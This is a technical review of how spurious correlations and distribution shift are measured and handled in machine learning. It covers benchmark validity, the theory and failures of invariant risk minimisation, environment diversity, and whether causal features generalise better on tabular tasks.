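The published values are probably averages per example, since they are so small. If the logarithm is natural, Waterbirds' value of 1.32 corresponds, for example, to ERM giving the correct label a probability of 0.20 and the reweighted model giving it 0.75. CelebA's value of 2.39 would mean that the reweighted model gives the correct label about 11 times the probability that ERM does. On NICO++ the value is −0.47, so reweighting makes predictions for the worst group worse, and Bell and colleagues conclude that spurious correlation is not the main difficulty there.

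The table gives results for seven of the eight benchmarks, for Colored MNIST, and for two datasets built as checks. Citybirds copies the design of Waterbirds but uses urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants uses the continent as its cue, which a simple classifier could not detect in the pictures better than chance. The last column shows how much the correlation with other benchmarks falls for each unit of difference in $K$.

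| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups under ERM (points) | Spread across methods (points) | Fall in agreement per unit of $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
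| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (objects on changed backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

They judge that ImageNetBG fails all three tests and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third. They treat the other benchmarks, including NICO++, as valid.

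They set no numerical threshold, so the cutoff is a judgement. A spread across methods of 3.0 points passes and one of 2.2 fails. A slope of 0.15 passes and one of 0.03 fails, although each slope is estimated from a handful of benchmarks. Animals vs. Plants passes the first two tests although it has no usable cue, so those tests can detect differences in difficulty unrelated to spurious correlation.

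The two failures among established benchmarks can also be disputed. SubpopBench has no background labels for ImageNetBG, so it uses the nine classes as groups. If changing the backgrounds lowered accuracy equally in every class, the first test would not detect a problem, even though the models relied on the background.

The finding that MultiNLI fails depends on comparing it with image benchmarks, because the study has only one other text benchmark, CivilComments, and a slope can't be fitted to a single comparison. But Bell and colleagues say that $K$ values from BERT, their language model, are not comparable with those from ResNet-50, their image network. A low $K$ may also mean only that reweighting works badly. In *Change is Hard*, reweighting raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 66.8% to 68.8%, while GroupDRO raised it to 76.0%.

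### What else can raise K

A simpler measure of a spurious correlation is the mutual information between cue and label, which depends only on how often they occur together and not on whether a model can detect the cue. A network that receives only grey images cannot use colour, however well colour predicts the label. $K$ is meant to capture how strong the correlation is, how easy the cue is to learn and how hard the label is to learn. $K$ rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA, and fell when they replaced Waterbirds' backgrounds with plain grey. Changing the learning rate or batch size barely altered how the benchmarks' $K$ values compared.

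But $K$ can be high even when the cue hardly predicts the label. In CheXpert, the cue is the patient's race and gender, and its mutual information with the label is below 0.001, compared with 0.37 in Waterbirds. The two datasets nevertheless have almost the same $K$. Class imbalance is a likely reason, because about 90% of CheXpert's images belong to one class, and weighting groups equally also weights the classes equally. For an image that gives no useful information, ERM would assign the rare class a probability of about 10% and the reweighted model about 50%, which gives $K = \ln 5 \approx 1.6$ without any spurious cue. So two benchmarks with the same $K$ may be difficult for different reasons, which weakens the third test.

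### Choosing a method through the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose choosing a method for a new dataset by calculating the dataset's $K$, finding the valid benchmark with the closest value, and using the method that does best on that benchmark. They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new dataset. One was Dollar Street, which contains photographs of household objects from around the world, with regions as groups.

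GroupDRO had the highest average over all benchmarks, and ReSample, which draws equally from each group, had the highest average over valid benchmarks only. The recipe did at least as well as both on five of the eight datasets, but its gains were mostly under one point, and on MetaShift it picked a method that scored 7.7 points lower than ReSample. Averaged over the eight datasets, worst-group accuracy was 71.8% with the recipe, 71.5% with GroupDRO and 72.3% with ReSample.

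With so few benchmarks, a benchmark's nearest neighbour may still be far from it. MetaShift's nearest neighbour was Colored MNIST, 0.62 away in $K$, and CelebA's was CheXpert, more than one unit away. CivilComments had no valid neighbour among the text benchmarks.

The recipe also requires labels for the cue. Someone who has them can compare a few methods on their own validation data, which is more informative than a score on someone else's data. GroupDRO, ReSample, ReWeight and CRT (which retrains the last layer on class-balanced data) are reasonable candidates, because they combined high typical scores with little variation across benchmarks. $K$ is more useful as a first check, since it takes only two training runs. If reweighting barely changes the predictions for the worst group, something other than the cue may be the problem.

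### Small datasets with few counterexamples

Methods can rank differently even on the same photographs. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five methods for correcting a trained classifier when data are scarce. Most of its datasets have 800 training and 200 validation images. In one version of each dataset, the cue matches the label in 98% of images in both classes. In the other version, the cue is evenly split in one class and 98% one-sided in the other class.

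P-ClArC and RR-ClArC look for the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the spurious cue. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The table shows accuracy averaged equally over the four groups. In Camelyon17, the cue is the colour cast of slides from two hospitals.

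| Method | Camelyon17, both classes skewed | Camelyon17, one class skewed | Mean of all nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.3% | 75.4% | 64.7% |
| DFR | 63.2% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| GroupDRO | 72.6% | 81.0% | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | 72.1% | 81.5% | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3% | 75.1% | 78.9% |
| CFKD | 78.7% | 75.4% | 84.1% |

On Camelyon17, DFR moves from last of the five methods to first when the skew changes, and RR-ClArC moves from first to last. Each column starts from a single trained classifier, so chance may explain part of this. The amount of data also matters. DFR was the best method on the full CelebA in *Change is Hard*, but with 800 images and both classes skewed it lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%. It had only 32 balanced images to retrain on, and the classifier already got all of them right, so there was almost no error to learn from.

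CFKD's lead should be discounted somewhat, because Bender helped to develop the method and the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. Delzer and Bender use this teacher as a stand-in for a human expert. Their results support CFKD where such an expert is available, but their experiments did not give all the methods the same information.

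$K$ is practical only if the cue labels are accurate enough, because it becomes less able to detect a cue as label errors increase. Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain cue labels automatically with SpRAy, a tool that clusters maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. SpRAy gave no usable labels on four of the nine datasets. On one CelebA dataset, where the cue was a watermark's opacity, only 20% of the images it placed in one of the rare groups belonged there.

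In most datasets, each rare group had only two validation images, too few for choosing settings. A model that is right half the time on such a group will get both images right a quarter of the time. For P-ClArC on one version of CelebA, the setting with the best validation score did not do best in testing.

### Comparing benchmarks with known shortcuts

Agreement between benchmarks is indirect evidence, since two could agree and both be wrong. Where researchers already know which cues models use, they can check a benchmark against those cues. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* for models trained on SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset in which a model must find the answer in a given passage.

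The study used five known shortcuts, such as picking an answer close to words from the question. For each shortcut, the researchers divided SQuAD's validation questions into those it answers correctly and those it does not, and measured the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. They compared the resulting ranking of models with the rankings from five out-of-distribution datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when half of all pairs of models are in the same order.

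The last column of the table reverses the roles. It shows how much a model relied on the shortcuts after training on each dataset.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Average drop after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

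(A second table in the paper gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, which leaves the order unchanged.)

NaturalQuestions ranks only about 55% of model pairs in the same order as the shortcut ranking, compared with 85% for ordinary in-distribution accuracy. Being out-of-distribution therefore doesn't make a dataset a better test of reliance on these cues. A high τ also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark's top model is the one that depends least on shortcuts. NewsQA's ranking agrees well with the shortcut ranking overall, but the top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions can depend 23% more on shortcuts than the best available model.

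Models trained on the other datasets also relied on SQuAD's shortcuts, so the same cues evidently work in several of them. A model can then use its shortcut on a new dataset without losing accuracy, as with a misspecified split. That makes TriviaQA's high agreement surprising, because training on TriviaQA produced nearly five times as much reliance as training on SQuAD. One possible explanation is that a generally stronger model may both score higher on TriviaQA and cope better when a shortcut fails. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions explains those datasets' low agreement. They covered only one task and a few shortcuts, so a dataset with high agreement in their study could still fail to detect reliance on other shortcuts.

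### Newer and larger models

ResNet-50 and BERT are old networks, and a benchmark that is valid for them may not be valid for newer ones. *Change is Hard* provides some evidence on this by comparing DFR with ERM across 11 pretrained image networks. On Waterbirds, DFR did better with all 11. On NICO++, with group labels available, it did worse with eight, tied with two and did better with one. The disagreement between the two benchmarks is therefore not limited to one network.

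The choice of network often mattered more than the choice of method. With ERM, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.7% for a network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, but 40.4% for the image encoder of CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on pictures with their captions. These experiments trained the networks further on each dataset, so they do not measure how well a vision-language model answers questions about a picture without that training.

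$K$ has no direct equivalent for that use, because it compares two training runs and most people use such models without training them. The approach of Štefánik and colleagues is easier to adapt, and *SpuriVerse* and *CueClash* already support comparisons of that kind. Running the same set of models on both would show whether the same models rely least on misleading cues in each.

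## Judging whether the training environments can reveal invariant features

A training method can fail on a sound benchmark because the training environments contain too little information to separate invariant features from spurious ones. For example, if technicians at every training hospital mark cancer patients' X-rays in the same way, a method cannot learn from those hospitals' records that the marks are unreliable elsewhere. Even when invariant features exist and determine the label, the training data may not be enough to identify them.

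### How many environments IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, calculated how many environments IRM needs in a simple model. The label is 1 or −1, and each feature is Gaussian with a mean that changes sign with the label. The invariant features have the same means and variances in every environment, but each environment has its own means and variance for the spurious features. The invariant features are only partially informative about the label, and the spurious features add information. IRM's constraint is meant for this case.

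Suppose the input is a linear mixture of these features, the representation is also linear, and data are unlimited. If there are more environments than spurious features, then, barring coincidences, any useful representation that satisfies the constraint uses none of the spurious features. If there are not, and the environments' means are linearly independent, some representation uses the spurious features, satisfies the constraint exactly and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor. IRM minimises training error subject to the constraint, so it favours this representation over the invariant one.

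An example with two cues shows how a spurious representation can pass. Each cue has variance 1, and the table gives its mean when the label is 1.

| Environment | First cue | Second cue | Sum of the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second training environment | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Test environment | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Each cue's relation to the label changes between the two training environments, but the relation between their sum and the label stays the same. An invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1 predicts the label correctly 84% of the time on its own. A classifier that combines this feature with the sum is right 99% of the time in training but only 7% in testing. A third training environment with cue means of 1 and 0 would show that the sum's relation to the label can change, but one with cue means of 3 and 0 would not.

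Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for linear regression requires even more environments, roughly 1,090 for 1,000 input dimensions and a representation of rank 10. PACS has three for training. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because a change of camera might alter a thousand features together. The number of environments needed depends on how many ways the cues can vary independently, which nobody knows for photographs.

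### Predictors that are invariant only near the training data

Nonlinear models can satisfy IRM's penalty almost perfectly without learning a rule that holds in other environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor that switches between two rules. It uses only invariant features when the spurious features fall within a ball around their typical values in any training environment, and uses all features otherwise, as ERM would.

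Few training examples lie outside the balls, so the penalty is tiny. With 100 spurious features and balls about 1.4 times as wide as the typical spread of the examples, the predictor departs from the invariant rule on fewer than four training examples in a million. In a test environment far from all the training ones, nearly every example lies outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM. If the cues have reversed strongly enough, it gets almost every example wrong.

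The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. A training set of ordinary size would contain no examples outside the balls, so training on it would neither encourage the switch nor rule it out. A low penalty is therefore weak evidence about distant environments. The guarantee would be better if the training environments covered the whole range of spurious values, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that ERM would then do about as well.

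### A penalty that accepts the wrong predictor

That construction needs environments that barely overlap, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* Their counterexample instead uses environments that contain exactly the same inputs. It reduces Colored MNIST to two variables, shape and colour, each coded as 1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment, while colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other.

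The model minimises squared error, so its best prediction is the average label for each input. The table gives these averages and three predictors for images with shape 1. For shape −1, the signs and the colours are reversed.

| | Colour 1 | Colour −1 |
|---|---|---|
| True average, first environment | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| True average, second environment | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 |
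| IRMv1 with a very large penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 |

IRMv1 depends on colour more than ERM does. Its penalty measures only whether rescaling all the predictions would reduce the error. In both environments, the prediction of 0.96 is slightly too high and the prediction of 0.29 is too low, but these errors cancel exactly, so the penalty is zero. When colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time in testing, half the mean squared error is 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for IRMv1.

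Adding more environments of the same kind does not help IRMv1 find the invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues show that its limiting solution stays the same for any number of training environments in which colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time. The solution becomes the invariant predictor only if the average disagreement is between about 29% and 71%, where colour is a weak cue.

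All three predictors in this example give the sign of the shape, so their accuracy is 90% in every environment and the harm is only to the model's confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. On the original version, the large-penalty solution is the invariant predictor. The counterexample still shows that a predictor can have a penalty of zero without being invariant.

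Finite samples cause the opposite problem. Suppose that shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time in three environments, but the samples give 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%. In Kamath and colleagues' example, only a predictor that always outputs 0 then satisfies the constraint exactly. A very large $\lambda$ can therefore rule out a useful model, and the right value depends on the amount of data.

### A coding objective that cannot detect a reversal

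An invariance condition is also useless if it applies to a quantity that stays the same when a cue reverses. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, found this problem in an objective that spreads out the whole dataset while packing each class into a few directions. In their model, a stable feature always equals the label and a cue disagrees with it with probability $\delta$. A representation that records only the cue falls short of the best possible score by

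$$\frac12 \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{a^2}{1+a}\,\delta(1-\delta)\right)$$

where $a$ depends on the precision of the coding. Swapping $\delta$ and $1-\delta$ leaves this unchanged. With $a = 4$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the cue scores 0.278 out of a possible 0.294, and a classifier trained on it errs 1% of the time. If the cue reverses, the score is still 0.278 but the classifier errs 99% of the time.

Zhou, Bi and colleagues then required, by analogy with IRM, that one linear transformation of the representation be optimal for this objective in every training environment. The cue-only representation meets that requirement exactly, even when $\delta$ differs between environments. In that case it would violate IRM's own constraint under squared error or cross-entropy, because the label's probability given the cue would also differ between environments.

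The result applies to nearly optimal scores. When all combinations of stable feature and cue occur in training, the exact optimum makes no test errors. The theory does not establish which solution gradient descent would reach. On Waterbirds, a network trained with this objective correctly classified only 10.9% of waterbirds on land, but it was trained from scratch on a small dataset, so the objective may not be the only reason for the low accuracy.

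### Environments that differ too little

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how differently the environments disturb the cues. (They are a different team from Zhou, Bi and colleagues.) Let $Z$ be the invariant features and $S_j$ the $j$th spurious feature. Their separation measure $\gamma$ is

$$\gamma^2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j \big(\max_e \mathbb{E}_e[S_j \mid Z] - \min_e \mathbb{E}_e[S_j \mid Z]\big)^2\Big]$$

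The quantity $\gamma$ is the largest difference between environments in the average value of any cue, for inputs with the same invariant features. In the paper's main model, each cue equals the label times a strength $\mu_e$ for environment $e$, plus noise. If the strengths are the same in all environments, $\gamma = 0$, and no amount of data can identify the invariant features.

A single spurious cue can make $\gamma$ positive, so a positive value doesn't guarantee that the environments can reveal the invariant features. If hospitals differ in how technicians mark X-rays but all use the same machine for the sickest patients, comparing hospitals can reveal that the marks are spurious but not that the machine is. Zhou, Li and colleagues also require the differences between environments to cover every spurious direction. Meeting this condition in full takes more environments than spurious features,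 the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found. Under this condition, the data needed per environment grow as $1/\gamma^2$, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples the amount needed.

Even when the data identify the invariant features, finding them may take too long. Zhou, Li and colleagues construct problems that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate amount of data, but only in exponential time. Any fast algorithm for these problems would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that they assume is hard. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) relies only on the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP. It proves that deciding whether two environments share any non-trivial invariant linear predictor is NP-hard, even when the data would identify such a predictor.

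Both results are about the worst case, and Gu and colleagues also give an efficient method for data with a suitable low-dimensional structure. But in synthetic tests with only 20 features, four of them invariant, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search, which is impractical with many features.

The experiments on images are harder to interpret. The table gives worst-group accuracy with environments that Zhou, Li and colleagues call low or high in diversity.

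| Dataset | Diversity | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | low ($\gamma = 0$) | 54% | 61% | |
| Colored MNIST | high ($\gamma = 0.8$) | 76% | 84% | |
| CelebA | low | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| CelebA | high | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| Waterbirds | low | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Waterbirds | high | 84% | 86% | 87% |

Accuracy rises with diversity for every method, including ERM, which does not use the environments. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the high-diversity setting also removes the bias shared by the training environments, so the cue predicts the label less well in training. IRM's lead over ERM shrinks there, from six points to one or two. On Colored MNIST, IRM leads by seven points even at $\gamma = 0$, where comparing environments should not help identify invariant features. Some of its advantage must come from something else, such as regularisation or tuning.

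Grunenwald and colleagues tested the effect of diversity more directly in their experiments on text. They kept an inserted cue's average agreement with the label fixed and varied only the gap in agreement between two training environments. With an average of 85%, for example, a gap of 20 points means the cue agrees with the label 75% of the time in one environment and 95% in the other. With no gap, IRM did no better than ERM. Even a small gap often helped, and accuracy on reversed data tended to rise as the gap widened.

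They also tested a naturally occurring cue. Models had to tell two professions apart from short biographies, and the subject's gender matched the one typical of the profession in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other. When this association was completely reversed in testing, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43% for ERM and 79% for IRM. IRM did better on every pair, but for attorneys and paralegals it was still worse than guessing, with 47% accuracy compared with 8% for ERM.

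The researchers created these environments by resampling the biographies by gender, which favoured IRM. Grunenwald and colleagues mention earlier work that found little benefit from IRM when the environments were the natural genres of MultiNLI. IRM did better there when the environments were designed to differ in how often a known bias occurred.

### Training that loses invariant features

An invariance penalty can also make a model discard invariant features. *DivIL* defines over-invariance as keeping only some of the invariant features, where these predict the label as well as the full set in training but worse in testing. For example, a model may recognise an animal by its outline and ignore its coat, then fail when a bush hides the outline.

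To look for the problem, the researchers generated data with eight invariant and eight spurious features. All the invariant features had the same average strength but different amounts of noise. They trained networks with IRMv1 and with VREx, then set all but a few chosen inputs to zero. The size of the remaining internal response showed how much the network used those features. Some invariant features produced much weaker responses than others.

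Unequal responses alone do not prove that the penalty caused them. One of the less noisy features is enough to determine the label in these data, so a network trained by ERM might also not use the rest.

*DivIL*'s remedy is a loss that rewards the model for telling individual examples apart, which encourages it to keep more detail. On Colored MNIST, this raised test accuracy from 65.3% to 66.4% with IRM, from 67.1% to 67.5% with VREx and from 69.2% to 69.3% with Fishr. All three gains are smaller than the variation between runs. The gain was larger for language inference on text from unfamiliar sources, where accuracy was 59.2% compared with 55.5% for IRM. However, accuracy on familiar text also rose, so the richer features may simply have improved the model overall.

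### More variety, interventions and labels for the cue

Defenders of invariance can reply that the number of environments needed depends on the method. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) considers environments in which both the means and the covariances of the spurious features vary at random. In this setting, ERM and IRM can still fail unless there are more environments than spurious features. An algorithm that matches feature distributions within each class needs a number of environments that grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features.

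It does this by splitting the environments into groups. With the first group, it keeps as many feature dimensions as it can while making their covariances match within each class. It repeats this on the dimensions it kept with the next group, and so on. A combination of cues may match by coincidence in one group, like the sum in the two-cue example, but is unlikely to match in the next. The guarantee assumes that the invariant features satisfy class-conditional matching, so it does not cover a feature like digit shape when the mix of digits changes.

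Having several classes can also help by reducing the number of environments needed. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) uses the average features of each class and needs about $d_s/k + 1$ environments for $d_s$ spurious dimensions and $k$ classes. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and 100 classes, 11 environments could be enough if the classes' averages vary in different directions.

Interventions can supply the right kind of variety when adding environments does not. In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) separates two conditions that people often combine as "diversity". The environments must disturb the label's effects, so that feature sets that include those effects fail an invariance test. They must also disturb the label's causes, so that sets missing a cause fail.

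The hospital example shows why both conditions are needed. If two hospitals differ only in how many patients smoke, the combination of smoking and technicians' marks looks invariant. If they differ only in how technicians mark X-rays, a model that uses no features looks invariant, because cancer is equally common at both. When both conditions hold, the feature sets that look invariant are exactly those that contain all the direct causes and no effects.

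Real tests may not find invariant sets reliably. In Patel's simulations, two natural test designs rejected truly invariant sets 49% and 100% of the time, when they should have rejected them 5% of the time.

Labels for the cue make the task much easier. GroupDRO uses them, and in the low-diversity settings above it beat IRM by three points on CelebA and five on Waterbirds. Cue labels can also be used to split a single dataset into informative environments. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) proves that splitting examples by whether the cue agrees with the class label best exposes a classifier that uses only the cue. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour would always be right in one of the resulting environments and always wrong in the other.

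If the labels are noisy, this split can make an invariant feature's relationship with the label differ between the two groups. In the original Colored MNIST, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both groups. Suppose instead that colour matches the digit 90% of the time and 25% of the labels are flipped afterwards. Shape then agrees with the label 96% of the time where colour and label agree, but only 25% of the time where they don't, so an invariance method would reject shape along with colour.

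*ZIN* (2022) proves that, when the cue is unlabelled, environments inferred from the inputs and labels alone cannot in general identify all the invariant features. Identifying them also requires outside information, such as when or where each example was collected, and this information must meet certain conditions on how it relates to the cues.

### Checking the environments

Before using an invariance method, it helps to measure how strongly each suspected cue predicts the label in each environment, and to compare the differences between environments with what chance would produce. With 100 examples per environment, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.1, so four identical environments would typically show a range of about 0.2. Shuffling the environment labels and repeating the measurement gives a baseline for chance variation. Where possible, it is better to compare inputs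 with the same invariant features, since a cue's overall correlation can change just because the mix of inputs does.

Testing whether the environments can be told apart is a poor substitute for this check. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) argues that an invariance penalty can have no effect unless the input predicts the environment, and requires at least 0.05 nats of mutual information between the two. The training environments of Colored MNIST would fail this requirement if one checked shape and colour separately, because they differ only in how colour relates to the label. Near-perfect predictability is also a warning sign, because a network can then treat each environment separately, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear construction.

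Researchers should also check that the relation they hope to keep is the same in every environment. If hospitals diagnose the disease by different standards, or one site's annotators saw information that the others did not, a method may discard the feature it was meant to find. Environments should share enough feature values to make the comparison possible.

Two control experiments can show whether the method uses the environments. The first is to retrain it with shuffled environment labels. If it still beats ERM by as much, the gain does not come from comparing environments. The second is to add an artificial cue whose strength varies between environments about as much as the suspected cue's. If the method still relies on the artificial cue, it is unlikely to stop relying on the real one.

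With IRMv1, one should also compare predictions with actual label frequencies for each value of the cue in each environment. In Kamath and colleagues' example, the penalty is zero, but this comparison would show that the model predicts 0.29 where the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50.

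## Deciding whether to discard unstable features

Even if the training environments reveal which features are invariant, a model that uses only those features may be less accurate than one that uses all of them. At hospital A, for example, the technicians' marks help show which smokers with the infection have cancer, and a model that ignores the marks loses that information. Discarding the marks helps only if hospitals where they mean something else will also use the model.

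### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared the two policies on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, such as whether someone has diabetes, votes or is unemployed. The columns of a table have names, so Nastl and Hardt could use published research to judge which features affect the label. They sorted the features into sets:

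- **Causal features** almost certainly affect the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- **Arguably causal features** include the causal ones and any others that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may affect them too.
- **Anti-causal features** are almost certainly effects of the label and not causes of it.

For diabetes, the causal set contains sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis and insulin can cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal.

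Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. In each task, a model trains on some groups of people or institutions and is tested on a different group. The table lists eight of the shared tasks, and its last column gives the accuracy that a tuned tree-based model lost in the new environment, according to Gardner and colleagues.

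| Task | What differs in testing | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | region | 23 | 15 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Unemployment | education level | 26 | 21 | 11 | 1.3 |
| Voting | region | 54 | 36 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Diabetes | race | 25 | 17 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Hospital mortality | type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | 6.3 |
| College completion rate | type of institution | 118 | 34 | 11 | 11.2 |
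| Public health insurance | disability status | 19 | 16 | 8 | 14.5 |
| ASSISTments (a pupil's next answer) | school | 15 | 13 | 9 | 34.5 |

In all 16 tasks, models using all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new environment, allowing for statistical error. Models using the arguably causal features came second, and those using only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the models using all the features also lost significantly less accuracy in the new environment than those using only causal features. The causal-only model lost less accuracy in one task, hospital mortality, but only because it predicted the majority label for every patient.

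Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones also raised accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks that had anti-causal features. On their own, anti-causal features did no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and sometimes did far worse than one in the new environment. The infection in the hospital example is similar, because it is an unstable predictor alone but a stable one when combined with smoking.

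IRM and four related methods require several training environments, so they could run on only eight tasks. On those tasks, they did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of six tasks.

Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features per task to check that their result did not depend on how they had sorted the features. Almost none beat the full set, except in ASSISTments, where dropping the skill that a question tests raised accuracy at new schools. That skill surely affects whether a pupil answers correctly, so including a causal feature lowered accuracy in this case. They don't explain why, but a skill's difficulty may depend on what the school has taught. They point to a similar case in social science, where smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but much less in California.

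### What the comparison leaves open

The theory behind causal features assumes that a model has all the direct causes of the label, but the causal sets were too small for that. Five features out of 7,491 cannot include everything that affects whether a patient dies. *When Shifts Happen*, a set of slides about these tasks by Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, reports out-of-distribution accuracies for XGBoost, a standard tree-based method, of 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. Nearly the whole gap between using causal features and using all of them comes from leaving out plausible causes. A simple neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal set than with all features (73.8% against 73.3%). These results are strong evidence against keeping only the features one is sure are causal, but weak evidence that clearly non-causal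 features help.

The sorting may also have failed to pick out stable features. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) looked at three tasks where the causal set did especially badly. They found that many "causal" features, such as race and place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relation to the label changed most, while for many of the other features it hardly changed. They conclude that either the sorting was wrong or unrecorded variables were interfering.

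Some of this instability is not very surprising. The public insurance task splits people by disability, and the features that changed include difficulties with sight and memory. A cause's relation to the label can also change merely because another cause has become more common, as smoking did near the shipyard.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) gives a more detailed argument about unrecorded variables. In its simulation, a hidden variable affects both a feature and the label, and its distribution differs between environments. The label rises with the feature inside every environment, but a regression on the pooled data learned that it falls. IRM and GroupDRO learned much the same wrong trend. Adding another feature that carries information about the hidden variable improved predictions, even though the added feature did not cause the label. For example, if nobody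 recorded asbestos exposure, a patient's postcode could partly stand in for it, but only as reliably as postcode and exposure stay linked.

The tree-based model lost less than seven points of accuracy on 11 of the 14 TableShift tasks, even though Gardner and colleagues included only datasets with a statistically significant loss. They also found that accuracy in the training environments and the change in label frequencies together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy in the new environments. That figure pools easy and hard tasks, so it is weak evidence about any single task. Still, a change in label frequencies can lower accuracy substantially without reversing any cue.

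A simulation by Machlanski and colleagues shows how much the size of the shift matters. The label is

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ is the stable feature, $\mathbf{r}$ holds the unstable ones and $s$ is 1 in training. They compared $s = 1$ with $s = -1$ in testing, and the stable feature won only in the second case. One can work out what happens in between. If $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are independent, and the noise and $\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r}$ both have variance 1, the mean squared error is $1 + (1-s)^2$ with all features and $1 + s^2$ with $x$ alone. Using everything is better until $s$ falls below one half, so the unstable features must lose half their effect before they do any harm.

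Machlanski and colleagues call $\mathbf{r}$ non-causal, but it appears in the equation for $y$ as a cause would. The simulation is about stable and unstable features, whether or not they are causes.

### Average accuracy and the worst case

Among all predictors, the one based on the direct causes has the smallest maximum error over every possible intervention on the features. This doesn't guarantee the best typical accuracy, and another predictor may do better after a mild intervention. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, likewise proved that an invariant subset of features is optimal against an adversary who picks the test environment. They also gave examples with very diverse environments where using this subset beats pooling the data even on average.

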